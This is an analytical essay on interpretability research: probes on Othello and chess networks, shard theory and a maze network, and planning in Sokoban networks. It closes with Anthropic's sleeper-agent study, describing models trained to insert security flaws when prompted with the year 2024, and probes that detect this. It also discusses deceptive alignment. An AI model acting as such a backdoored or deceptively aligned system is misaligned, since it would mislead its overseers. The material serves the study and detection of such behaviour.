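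Another of their programs chose whichever move would make a linear probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network relied on the board that the probe read, these choices should have caused it to make more illegal moves. But the program succeeded in only 54.1% of games against the same network, fewer than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards read by probes played no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks.

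This conclusion can't be applied directly to Othello-GPT, where several teams have changed the predictions by editing the network's internal board. Chess has more complicated rules, and Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, while Nanda's edits worked around the fourth of eight layers. A probe on the last layer might read a leftover copy of a board that the network had used earlier. Balogh and Jelasity's results do show that the Othello findings can't be generalized to all game-playing networks, and that a low error rate in ordinary games is a poor guide to the errors an opponent can provoke.

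### The argument moves to the definition

By this point the two sides could agree on most of the measurements. The network's activations contain an accurate representation of the board, a linear probe can read it, editing it changes the network's predictions, and many local rules help to compute it. The two sides still disagreed about whether to call this a world model, and several definitions of that term appeared after the findings they were meant to classify.

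Mitchell asks for a representation that is causal, abstract, relevant to the task, and efficient to use. She judges that Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant but that nobody has shown it to be abstract or efficient. She set out these criteria in an essay that already discusses the probes, the interventions and the heuristics post, so the network's failure to meet them can't count as a successful forecast. The criteria may still be good, and they clearly come from an older idea of what a model is for. Her more useful proposal is to ask what questions a model should be able to answer, how much work the answers should take, and how well the model should adapt to new situations. Researchers could settle those points before the next experiment.

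Three of the original Othello researchers proposed the looser definition described at the start, in which a simple function can read the state of the world from the activations. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues adds that the world model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input, and "emergent", meaning that the output doesn't already reveal the state. A world model is causal if it helps determine some aspect of the output.

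In Othello, whether a square is occupied would not count as "learned", because the 2022 paper notes that a linear function of the moves can determine it. Determining who owns the disc does require the network, which agrees with Garg's floors. The 2025 paper also allows for a network that combines a world model with what it calls brittle heuristics, and says that earlier studies had found this combination in Othello-GPT. Under this definition, the 2024 post would not be an objection.

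The definition of a world model narrowed somewhat between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 Li and colleagues described world models as understandable models of the process that produces the sequences, although they also said that in Othello the "world" is the current board position. That process includes the rules by which one board becomes the next. The 2025 definition covers only the state and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, leaves the effects of actions to future work. They explain that they were aiming for a minimal set of criteria. Even so, if the 2022 description is read as claiming that the network models the rules, the 2025 definition does not support that claim.

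Other researchers haven't settled on one meaning of "world model" either. Chawla and colleagues write that recent work has converged on the state-based sense and cite Mitchell, among others, though in her own essay she asks for more than a representation of state. In the same year, Cao and colleagues call world models "inherently dynamic" and treat reading the board from the network as insufficient.

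Another approach is to keep the word as it is and ask what a given use of it commits someone to. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, applies this to Ng's 2023 claim in his newsletter *The Batch* that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". Ng connected this conclusion to a qualified form of understanding and acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding.

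Wu's argument uses two imaginary systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They answer every question about the map identically, including questions nobody had thought of when the map was made. Both then receive complete reports of the connections between six places in a new environment. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, so even perfect use of a map doesn't show that a system can make another.

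In the same way, Wu accepts that Othello-GPT learned a board representation and uses it to predict moves. This supports Ng's claim if "world model" means only that. It doesn't show that the trained network could learn the rules of another game from examples, or decide which examples would be worth seeing. Wu argues that anyone who attributes these abilities to the network needs other evidence, but doesn't claim that it lacks them.

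Ng's conclusion also moves from a small network to large language models. Nanda is cautious about this step because a language model has many uses for its capacity, while Othello-GPT has only one task. Knowing the board is valuable for that task, so Othello-GPT can use about 128 of its 512 dimensions to represent it. Nanda thinks language models probably do form world models sometimes, but that experiments on them are needed to find out how often.

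### What either side could have ruled out in 2021

The Othello results would have been much more informative about the earlier theories if people on each side had said beforehand which results they did not expect. The published positions were not specific enough to be refuted. The table lists more specific statements that someone could have made in 2021 and that the results would have refuted. These are reconstructions written with knowledge of the results, and many sceptics and supporters would have declined to make them.

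| Result | A sceptic's statement that it would have refuted | A supporter's statement that it would have refuted |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear probe misreads 1.7% of squares, against 26.2% on an untrained network, and edits change the predicted moves | "Training on moves alone will not produce a board that affects predictions." | None |
| Linear probes fail for black and white | None | "A linear probe will read the colour of each disc." |
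| Linear probes reach about 99% for "mine" and "theirs", against a floor of 0.81 | "Whatever a linear probe can read will come from who placed each disc." | "The network will need a nonlinear code for who owns each disc." |
| Many neurons apply local and sometimes contradictory rules | "Local rules will be too crude to add up to an accurate board." | "The network will compute the board with one short, general procedure." |
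| The championship version treats the same board differently after different move sequences | None | "Any network that usually plays legally will treat identical boards alike." |
| Networks trained on two games share one board representation | "The network will keep separate statistics for each game." | None |
| An opponent can force illegal moves from every chess network tested | None | "A network that has learned a game from millions of examples will follow its rules in any legal position." |

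## Goals in a maze network: predictions requested before the results

In early March 2023, a team of shard theorists asked readers to predict the results of a study before seeing them. The team had examined a small network that steers a mouse through mazes, and wanted to know whether it pursued one goal, several, or something harder to describe. The dispute over learned goals therefore has a better record of predictions than the Othello case, in which nobody wrote down in 2021 what they expected the network to contain.

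### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network while studying goal misgeneralization, in which a network stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and picks the mouse's next move, with no memory of earlier moves. It has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture.

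The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the network earned a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which always lay in the top-right 5×5 block. Training continued until the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every game.

In those mazes, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right" require almost the same moves, much like "reach doors" and "reach red things" in Hubinger and colleagues' example. When the cheese is elsewhere, the moves differ, and the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the upper right instead. In many mazes, the two routes share a path up to a fork, which the team called the decision square. In a set of test mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 69.1% of the time.

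### What the questionnaire asked

Alex Turner, who had set out shard theory with Quintin Pope, led the team. He wrote the questionnaire with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, two researchers he was mentoring, and posted it under his username, TurnTrout, as *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He explained that the team members had each recorded predictions during the project, partly to avoid "self-delusion from hindsight bias". He invited readers to post their own and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive or matched his hunches. He also asked readers not to treat the announcement as evidence, since researchers are less likely to share experiments that found nothing.

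Many of the questions included a numerical threshold. Readers gave probabilities that:

- a linear probe about halfway through the network would recover the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy;
- the team could edit activations so that the mouse reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without reducing its arrivals at the top right by more than a quarter;
- in at least 75% of random mazes, the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places by changing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of activations;
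- the team could easily retrain the network to seek only cheese, with less than 10% of the original computation.

Even these predictions left some room for argument. It isn't obvious what 70% accuracy means for a pair of coordinates, or whether a guess one square away counts as correct. One respondent couldn't decide whether 70% was high or low. People could also disagree about what counts as "easily" or "a range of" places.

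Other questions depended on judgement alone. For one, respondents estimated the probability that "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other roughly pursuing the top-right corner. Read literally, this is a prediction about what a team of shard theorists will say about their own experiment. Someone who thought shard theory was wrong but expected its supporters to see support for it in any result should have given a high number. One respondent wrote "conclude what you want" instead of a percentage. Another asked what "we will conclude" meant in a similar question about whether retraining was more promising than editing.

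The question closest to the theoretical dispute offered three options, with probabilities that had to add up to 100%. The network might have a "single mesa objective" that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either. TurnTrout did not specify what measurement would decide between the three.

### What readers answered

Seven people posted answers. One of them mostly wrote their own predictions, and the table gives the main answers from the other six.

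| Respondent | One objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Team concludes there are two sub-policies | Probe above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% | "conclude what you want" | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | no answer | no answer | no answer | 60% | 80% |
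| 6 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | 60% |

Some of these answers count less than others as prior predictions. Respondent 1 had talked to the team about its results and tried to answer as if those conversations had not happened, which Fischhoff's students could not do reliably. Respondent 6 had been studying a network trained on a related game and may have answered after the team published.

When the team published its main results on 11 March, it wrote that recent predictors had expected the network not to have learned a single misgeneralizing goal. That is a fair summary of respondents 1 to 4, who gave a single objective about 8% on average. They gave several contextual goals, the outcome that would have favored shard theory, only about 30%, and something weirder about 62%, if respondent 2's missing figure is the 0.5% left over. Respondent 1 explained that models are "kinda cursed" and said that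 their own practice is always to bet against people finding a clean structure, even if it is there.

A commenter asked whether the team had also written down what results to expect if a given assumption was true and if it was false. Without such a record, the commenter warned, someone who gets a prediction wrong has a good deal of freedom to explain the error away and keep their favorite assumptions.

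The likelihood ratio makes this precise. Suppose a respondent considers only shard theory, $S$, and a single objective, $O$. Their probability for a result $E$ mixes what they expect under each:

$$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + P(O)\,P(E \mid O).$$

Respondent 3 gave 70% to the conclusion about two sub-policies. The questionnaire recorded only that figure, not how likely the respondent thought the conclusion was under each theory. Someone who thinks shard theory is twice as likely as a single objective could reach 70% by expecting the conclusion 70% of the time under either theory, in which case the conclusion wouldn't favour either one. They could also reach 70% by expecting it 90% of the time under shard theory and 30% under a single objective, in which case it would favour shard theory by 3 to 1.

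### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. Turner and Grietzer looked through the channels while moving the cheese around the maze and found eleven whose patterns moved with it. In channel 55, for example, positive values of around 0.6 mark the position of the cheese, and most other values are slightly negative.

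Turner had a hunch that he could move the mouse by moving the positive values in channel 55. When he set a single activation in that channel to about 5.5 at a place he had chosen, the mouse often went there. This was the team's most striking result, but Turner admitted that in his excitement he had not recorded a prediction before trying it.

The edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. The team also tried changing all eleven channels at once. In one of the first three random mazes it showed, the network did not respond.

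The respondent who had written their own predictions gave a 75% chance that the team would fail to find a small set of activations, fewer than 10%, that it could edit to bring the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. Success meant getting the mouse there at least a third of the time. When the respondent asked for the figures, Turner estimated off the cuff that changing about eleven activations (0.03% of the layer) worked about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. On those figures, the forecast was wrong about the top left and correct about the bottom right. It was one of the most carefully worded predictions anyone posted, but the word "or" leaves it unclear how to score the whole.

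Turner also told this respondent that the team did not have answers to all its questions. He had included some of them so that readers couldn't guess what the team had found. This was sensible, but it meant that part of the questionnaire could never serve as a test. The March report also left out the team's work on linear probes, so it did not answer the question with the 70% threshold. The eleven channels make it likely that a probe would have succeeded, but they don't measure its accuracy.

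### Removing the cheese from the network's activations

The team came closer to answering its question about reducing cheese-seeking. It placed the mouse at the start of a maze and ran the network once with the cheese present and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector". The team then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every position the mouse could occupy.

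Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of about 96%, and the probability of turning towards the top right rose. The three respondents who gave numbers had put 70%, 66% and 50% on a reduction of at least 90%, and 55%, 60% and 25% on one of at least 99%. The drop would meet the first threshold but not the second. The comparison is only approximate, because the question was about how often the mouse reached the cheese, while the team reported the probability of one move.

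The team's first explanation was that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but adding it changed very little. A vector from one maze also had no effect in most others. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. This implied that a vector should work in any maze with cheese in the same place, and it did. It often worked when the cheese was up to two squares from that place in each direction.

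One reader raised the same doubt about channel 55, asking why Turner called it part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation" rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations that don't look like motivation. He used the phrase as shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse towards a target, and when there is cheese, the target follows it. In that sense, changing the recorded location is one way to change the motivation. He agreed with the reader that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable system.

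His usage is consistent, but it makes the evidence less useful for deciding between the theories. A network that searched for the best route to a single objective, the cheese, would also need to record where the cheese was, and falsifying that record would send the mouse to the wrong place.

The team also tested whether the eleven channels carry anything besides the cheese's location. It replaced the channels' values with those from another random maze and measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves.

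| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in different places |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the channels carried only the location, the 0.88% should have been close to zero. Turner thought these numbers were somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team still considered the hypothesis well supported, mainly because of what it saw in individual mazes. It noted that an average over a whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

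### Four apparent influences, one artifact

The team also looked for what determines the mouse's choice at the fork. It used logistic regression, which estimates the probability $p$ that the mouse reaches the cheese from a weighted sum of distances:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3 + \beta_4 d_4.$$

A negative weight $\beta$ means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as the corresponding distance grows. With four distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of new mazes, while always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese was correct in 69.1%. After a reader warned that correlated distances can produce misleading weights, the team ran a more thorough analysis.

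| Distance | Weight in the first analysis | Judgement after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 | Strong evidence of a real influence |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | Strong evidence of a real influence |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak evidence of a real influence |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 block, straight line | +1.326 | Statistical artifact |

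The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most for judging shard theory. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether this distance affected the mouse's choice after controlling for the number of steps. The team reported that they had used shard theory to predict this effect, and that the usual way of thinking about reinforcement learning did not predict it.

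A simple version of that usual view shows why. Suppose the network assigns a fixed value $R_c$ to the cheese and $R_t$ to the top right, and discounts each by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step the mouse must take to get there. With the cheese $d_c$ steps away and the top right $d_t$ steps away, it should choose the cheese when

$$\gamma^{d_c} R_c > \gamma^{d_t} R_t.$$

This condition depends only on the numbers of steps, so being close in a straight line doesn't make cheese behind a wall more attractive if the route to it is long.

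The two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated, which makes the variance of their estimated weights more than four times what it would otherwise be. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy. Turner later said that the main thing he would have changed about the first report was its presentation of the influence of straight-line distance as a headline result. So the effect that could most plausibly be called a prior prediction of shard theory was the least secure of the three that survived.

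The strongest influence was the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. This doesn't fit the simple discounting model either, and it fits shard theory well, since the network had earned all its rewards for cheese near that corner. But the team noticed it while watching videos of the mouse, before doing the statistics. Respondent 4, who had not seen the results, had given this influence a probability of 90%. They also gave 92% to the same distance measured in steps, which the second analysis did not support.

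One reader found the positive weight intuitive in hindsight, although the second analysis found that the effect was probably not real. The team had expected a negative weight, reasoning that a mouse far from the corner is in a situation less like the ones in which the network was rewarded. When the weight came out positive, the team said it was confused and suspected a fault in the statistics. The reader replied that they would intuitively have expected a positive weight, because a mouse with further to walk to the corner should be more willing to settle for the cheese. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the discounting model.

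### Had shard theory predicted any of this?

Before the maze results, critics had complained that shard theory was not yet a theory in the usual sense. One wrote that its proponents seemed mostly to be developing a language in which someone might eventually state falsifiable claims, and that "value" could replace "shard" in one of its central texts with little loss. Turner conceded that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake and that the work had not yet produced precise predictions.

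Turner did offer an informal prediction. He expected that a network trained on mazes whose exit is always red and somewhere in the right half would not simply search for the exit in every situation. It might have one component that favours going right and another that favours going towards red things, and be competent at both. This prediction rules out a network that simply searches for the exit in every situation, and the cheese network behaves much as he described. It is the best evidence that shard theory had some predictive content before the project.

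It can't count for much as a forecast of the cheese network's behaviour, though. Turner had watched Langosco and colleagues' videos of the mouse before he considered experimenting on the network. Several respondents also expected the behaviour without mentioning shard theory. Respondent 1 reasoned that the simplest thing for such a network to learn was to go right generally and head for the cheese when it was near.

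After the results came out, a reader praised the work but could not see its connection to shard theory, "other than it being Team Shard!" Turner replied with a list of claims he associated with the theory, including that agents have several goals that are active in different contexts, that their history of rewards helps predict which goals are active when, and that the goals consist of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. He wrote that the team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them."

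The team first expected those shards to be a goal of getting cheese and a goal of reaching the top-right region, and dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. It later realized that in some of those mazes the mouse settles well below the top-right region, and concluded that the network's goals were richer than a combination of those two. The team deserves credit for this correction, but the correction also shows that the result constrained the theory only loosely. The theory was compatible with two shards, more than two, or shards with unexpected targets.

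Turner felt that shard theory had helped him throughout the project and led him to the facts faster, but he had not yet worked out how much credit it deserved. He thought a careful answer would come from looking at his preregistered predictions and reasoning. This is the right standard, and it is stricter than the one most people apply to their own theories. Outsiders need to see the predictions to apply it, and Turner had promised to post the team's answers in a later retrospective.

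The March report did include a few of Turner's own probabilities. Early in the project he gave a 60% chance that adding and subtracting vectors, as with the cheese, could quickly change language models' values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, because similar vectors had failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% on 9 March after further results. In 2024, after researchers had steered several language models this way, he called this his most successful prediction ever and recalled standing by the idea while many colleagues were incredulous.

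The prediction was a good one, and he had published it. But the dated figures show that for a week or so he thought it more likely to be wrong than right, which his later account leaves out. The 60% is also hard to judge without knowing what chance his colleagues would have given. If they had said 10%, the outcome would favour his judgement over theirs by 6 to 1, but they left no numbers. And the idea concerns a technique for editing networks, which could work whether or not networks contain shards.

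### Whether the network could have tested the rival view

Another reader thought the network was too weak to show whether more capable agents would look like collections of shards or like planners with one objective. They expected that as performance improved, describing the system as a cheese-finder would become simpler and more accurate than describing it in terms of shards.

Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He also doubted that anyone "would have predicted in advance that it's too weak". This is a reasonable complaint about hindsight, since it is easy to call a network weak after it has produced an unwelcome result. But the complaint applies equally to his own side, and Hubinger and colleagues had published their general reservation about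 less advanced systems in 2019, well before anyone examined this network.

Another of Turner's answers to the reader weakens the test further. The reader asked whether a larger network of a different design could learn an explicit route-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was "basically ruled out" unless the design changed quite a bit, because search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. If he is right, the absence of search in this network was almost certain under both theories, so the likelihood ratio for that result is close to 1, however well the researchers established it.

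Turner and the reader also discussed a bet. The reader proposed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes, and offered even odds that a version of it would get the cheese over 90% of the time in test mazes. The reader put 20% on over 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. However, he wrote that the outcome would not much strengthen or weaken shard theory as applied to language models, so a correct prediction could do little to confirm it.

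The reader also correctly predicted that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region would reach it in over 95% of test mazes. Turner replied that Langosco and colleagues had already measured this. Some of the conflict between goals therefore seems to come from confining the cheese to a small region during training, as the reader suspected, although Turner had found a few videos in which the mouse missed the cheese even with the 15×15 network.

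The findings are evidence against one rival explanation, that the mouse is an agent that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts them by the number of steps. The best evidence is the strong influence of the cheese's distance from the corner. The uneven success of the edits adds some weaker evidence, since a general-purpose planner should have been able to reach a false target in the bottom right as easily as one in the top right. The team acknowledged that some cleverer utility function might still predict the mouse's behaviour and should be tested fairly.

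But the eleven channels, the cheese vector and the mouse's mixed behaviour fit both shard theory and what Hubinger and colleagues had written, so they barely help decide between the two. AXRP's introduction to its June 2023 interview with Pope described the larger question as whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The maze network has little bearing on that question because it can't easily represent search.

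The reader suggested an experiment that would have tested the claim that shard theory can predict a network's goals from its history of rewards. Researchers would train a network with cheese in both the top-right and the bottom-right corners, then look at where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese. Turner found the question interesting but was unsure of the answer. He leaned towards expecting one shard for going right, rather than a separate shard for each corner or something else.

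## Learned planning and hidden deception: findings under disputed names

Turner doubted that the maze network could easily represent search. Other researchers have found something much closer to search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. They have worked out in some detail how one of these networks plans its moves, but people can still disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues defined the term in 2019. In research on deception, Anthropic has detected misbehaviour in language models that it had trained to misbehave on cue, but this also leaves open whether ordinary training produces deceptive models.

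### A network that gains from waiting

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In January 2019, Guez and others described a network that played the game well even though its training was model-free, meaning it was given rewards but no planner and no model of what its moves would do. The network, called DRC, is recurrent, which means it carries some of its activations over from one move to the next. The version that later studies mostly examine also runs its three layers three times before each move.

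Guez and others inferred that the network planned, partly because it solved more levels if it received the opening position several times before it had to move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network and looked for the reason. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra time, on levels that required it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

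They also noticed that the player often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced the reward by 0.1. They suspected that training had favoured this pacing because it gave the network more time to compute. Giving the network six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network's later moves stayed the same for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the networks stood still, but the total time they spent pacing or standing hardly changed. A network that only reacted to the current position would have gained little from the extra time.

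### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They trained their own DRC network and used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations at that square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the layout of the level instead, and it did far worse. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths matched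 the eventual moves more closely when the network had more time.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. To change this, they added the probe's vector $w_k$ for an answer $k$ to the activations $g$ at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers marked the short route "never" and pointed the start of the long route in the right direction. The edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. At the third layer, it succeeded in 98.8% of levels with two routes for the player and 80.6% of levels with two routes for a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for vectors from random probes. The evidence from the first layer was weaker, since edits to a box's route succeeded in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

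Bush and colleagues measured both the network's plans and their influence on its moves. They support their claim that the network evaluates its plans with examples, which they describe as qualitative evidence. In one level, the network first represents an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried similar edits on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when the researchers counted success in any of the three other directions and excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the level. Their probe for the player's movements also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count. A later study of the same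 network suggests that edits often failed because the probes had also put weight on activations that merely correlated with the plan.

### How a path grows inside the network

That study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that researchers could read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, laid over the board like those in the maze network. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and classified 59 as "path channels", most of which stand for movement in a particular direction. A high value in a "down" channel at one square means that a box there will later move down.

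Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Direct edits to the player's movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe.

The researchers then examined the network's weights to see how it builds a path:

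1. Small filters detect the boxes, the player and the targets, and switch on path channels beside them.
2. Other filters extend each path to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension filters carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to emerge.
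4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the activations at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also made the extension filters 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained only on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kinds of filters and the same competition between directions.

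This process favours short routes without calculating their length. Suppose, as a simplification, that a route grows by one square at each end in every round. A route of 6 squares is then complete after 3 rounds and a route of 10 squares after 5, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this insight to make the network take the longer of two routes.

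These results largely settle the narrower question that Guez and others had raised, which was whether the network plans or plays well by using complicated rules of thumb that only look like planning. Researchers found paths on the board that improve with time, compete with each other and change the network's moves when edited. They would have had no particular reason to expect such paths if the network used only rules of thumb.

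### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that their work "answers, in the affirmative, the question of whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist". Bush and colleagues had claimed only planning, and don't use the term in their main text. The 2024 paper on the same network even reported, with low confidence, that the network did *not* search by generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. Its researchers had tried to train a probe for the value of a plan and failed. (They revised the paper after first posting it in July 2024, so this finding may be more recent than the paper's date.)

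The change came partly from new evidence. The 2025 paper found several plans represented at the same time and a mechanism for choosing between them, while the 2024 paper had found no sign of either. The rest of the change depends on what counts as a plan's value. In the 2025 paper, the path with the stronger activation wins, but activation strength isn't a prediction of reward. It ignores path length, and in the level with two equal routes, a built-in bias towards "down" broke the tie. Someone who requires a comparison of predicted rewards can therefore accept every measurement from 2025 and still agree with the 2024 conclusion.

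Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The network fits the search requirement well, since it builds candidate paths, discards those that hit obstacles and selects among the rest. It is harder to say whether the network represents an objective explicitly. Activations spread backwards from the targets, so it clearly represents where the boxes should go. That representation could be an objective, or it could just mark where the extension filters start. Ordinary route-finding programs raise the same question. Many spread outwards from the start until they reach the destination, without scoring whole routes, and most people would still say they search.

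Taufeeque and colleagues are less definite about the objective than about the mesa-optimizer. They write that the path channels "bear similarities to an internal value function", but a few paragraphs later refer to the network's "learned value function". In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it "sort of a value function" and then call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

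A network can be a mesa-optimizer whether or not its objective differs from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "robustly aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective in new situations as well as familiar ones, and "pseudo-aligned" if the two agree only on data like the training data. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the Sokoban network's values leave out the penalty for each step, but they call the difference benign, and the race between paths makes up for most of it. None of the Sokoban studies shows the network competently pursuing an outcome other than boxes on targets, which is the kind of failure that made mesa-optimizers a safety concern.

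Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged that their concern depends on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and they thought it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A network could therefore meet their definition without posing the danger they had in mind.

The Sokoban finding would count as a confirmed prediction only if someone had chosen a definition of planning before anyone examined the network. The table gives a definition that would have worked, but it was reconstructed with knowledge of the results.

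| Condition | What the Sokoban studies found |
|---|---|
| The activations contain at least two rival plans at the same time | Met in the levels that the researchers show |
| An identifiable quantity ranks the plans by their predicted outcomes, and editing it changes which plan wins | Partly met: editing the activations changes the plan, but their strength reflects obstacles and connections to targets, not expected reward |
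| The same quantity guides the choice in levels unlike those in training | Partly met: the network can solve larger levels after modification, but this doesn't test the ranking directly |
| Additional condition for a misaligned objective: where the learned objective and the reward favour different outcomes, the network competently pursues the learned one | Not shown |

On AXRP, Hubinger described his group's definition as "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* as an alternative. Under the intentional stance, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict what it does. The Sokoban network would arguably have met this looser definition in January 2019, making the claim true five months before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper and years before anyone looked inside the network.

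It is also unclear who should have been surprised. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that one could imagine a network learning an algorithm like tree search from reward alone, a claim about what is possible. The forum version of their argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, gives tic-tac-toe as a game that needs no mesa-optimizer because simple rules suffice. Sokoban is a much better candidate for one. But a shard theorist could point out that the plan emerges from many local influences that switch on in certain places and suppress one another. The result counts most clearly against people who thought model-free training could produce only reactive habits. It also counts somewhat against Turner's doubts about search in deep convolutional networks, because Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network of that type.

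### Probes on models trained to defect

The 2019 paper's most worrying case was deceptive alignment, in which a network would represent what its training rewards and work towards it only as a means to a different objective. Such a network might behave well throughout training and testing, so researchers hope to detect the deception from the network's activations.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when given a cue. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally with either year.

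The simplest probe needed only two short texts. In both, somebody asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}.$$

They scored a new prompt with activations $a$ by calculating $d \cdot a$ before the model had written any of its answer, so the probe couldn't simply detect flaws in the code. The two texts mentioned neither the cue nor the misbehaviour.

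The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random prompt that triggers misbehaviour higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with other cues, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. As expected, the probe didn't separate the prompts on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

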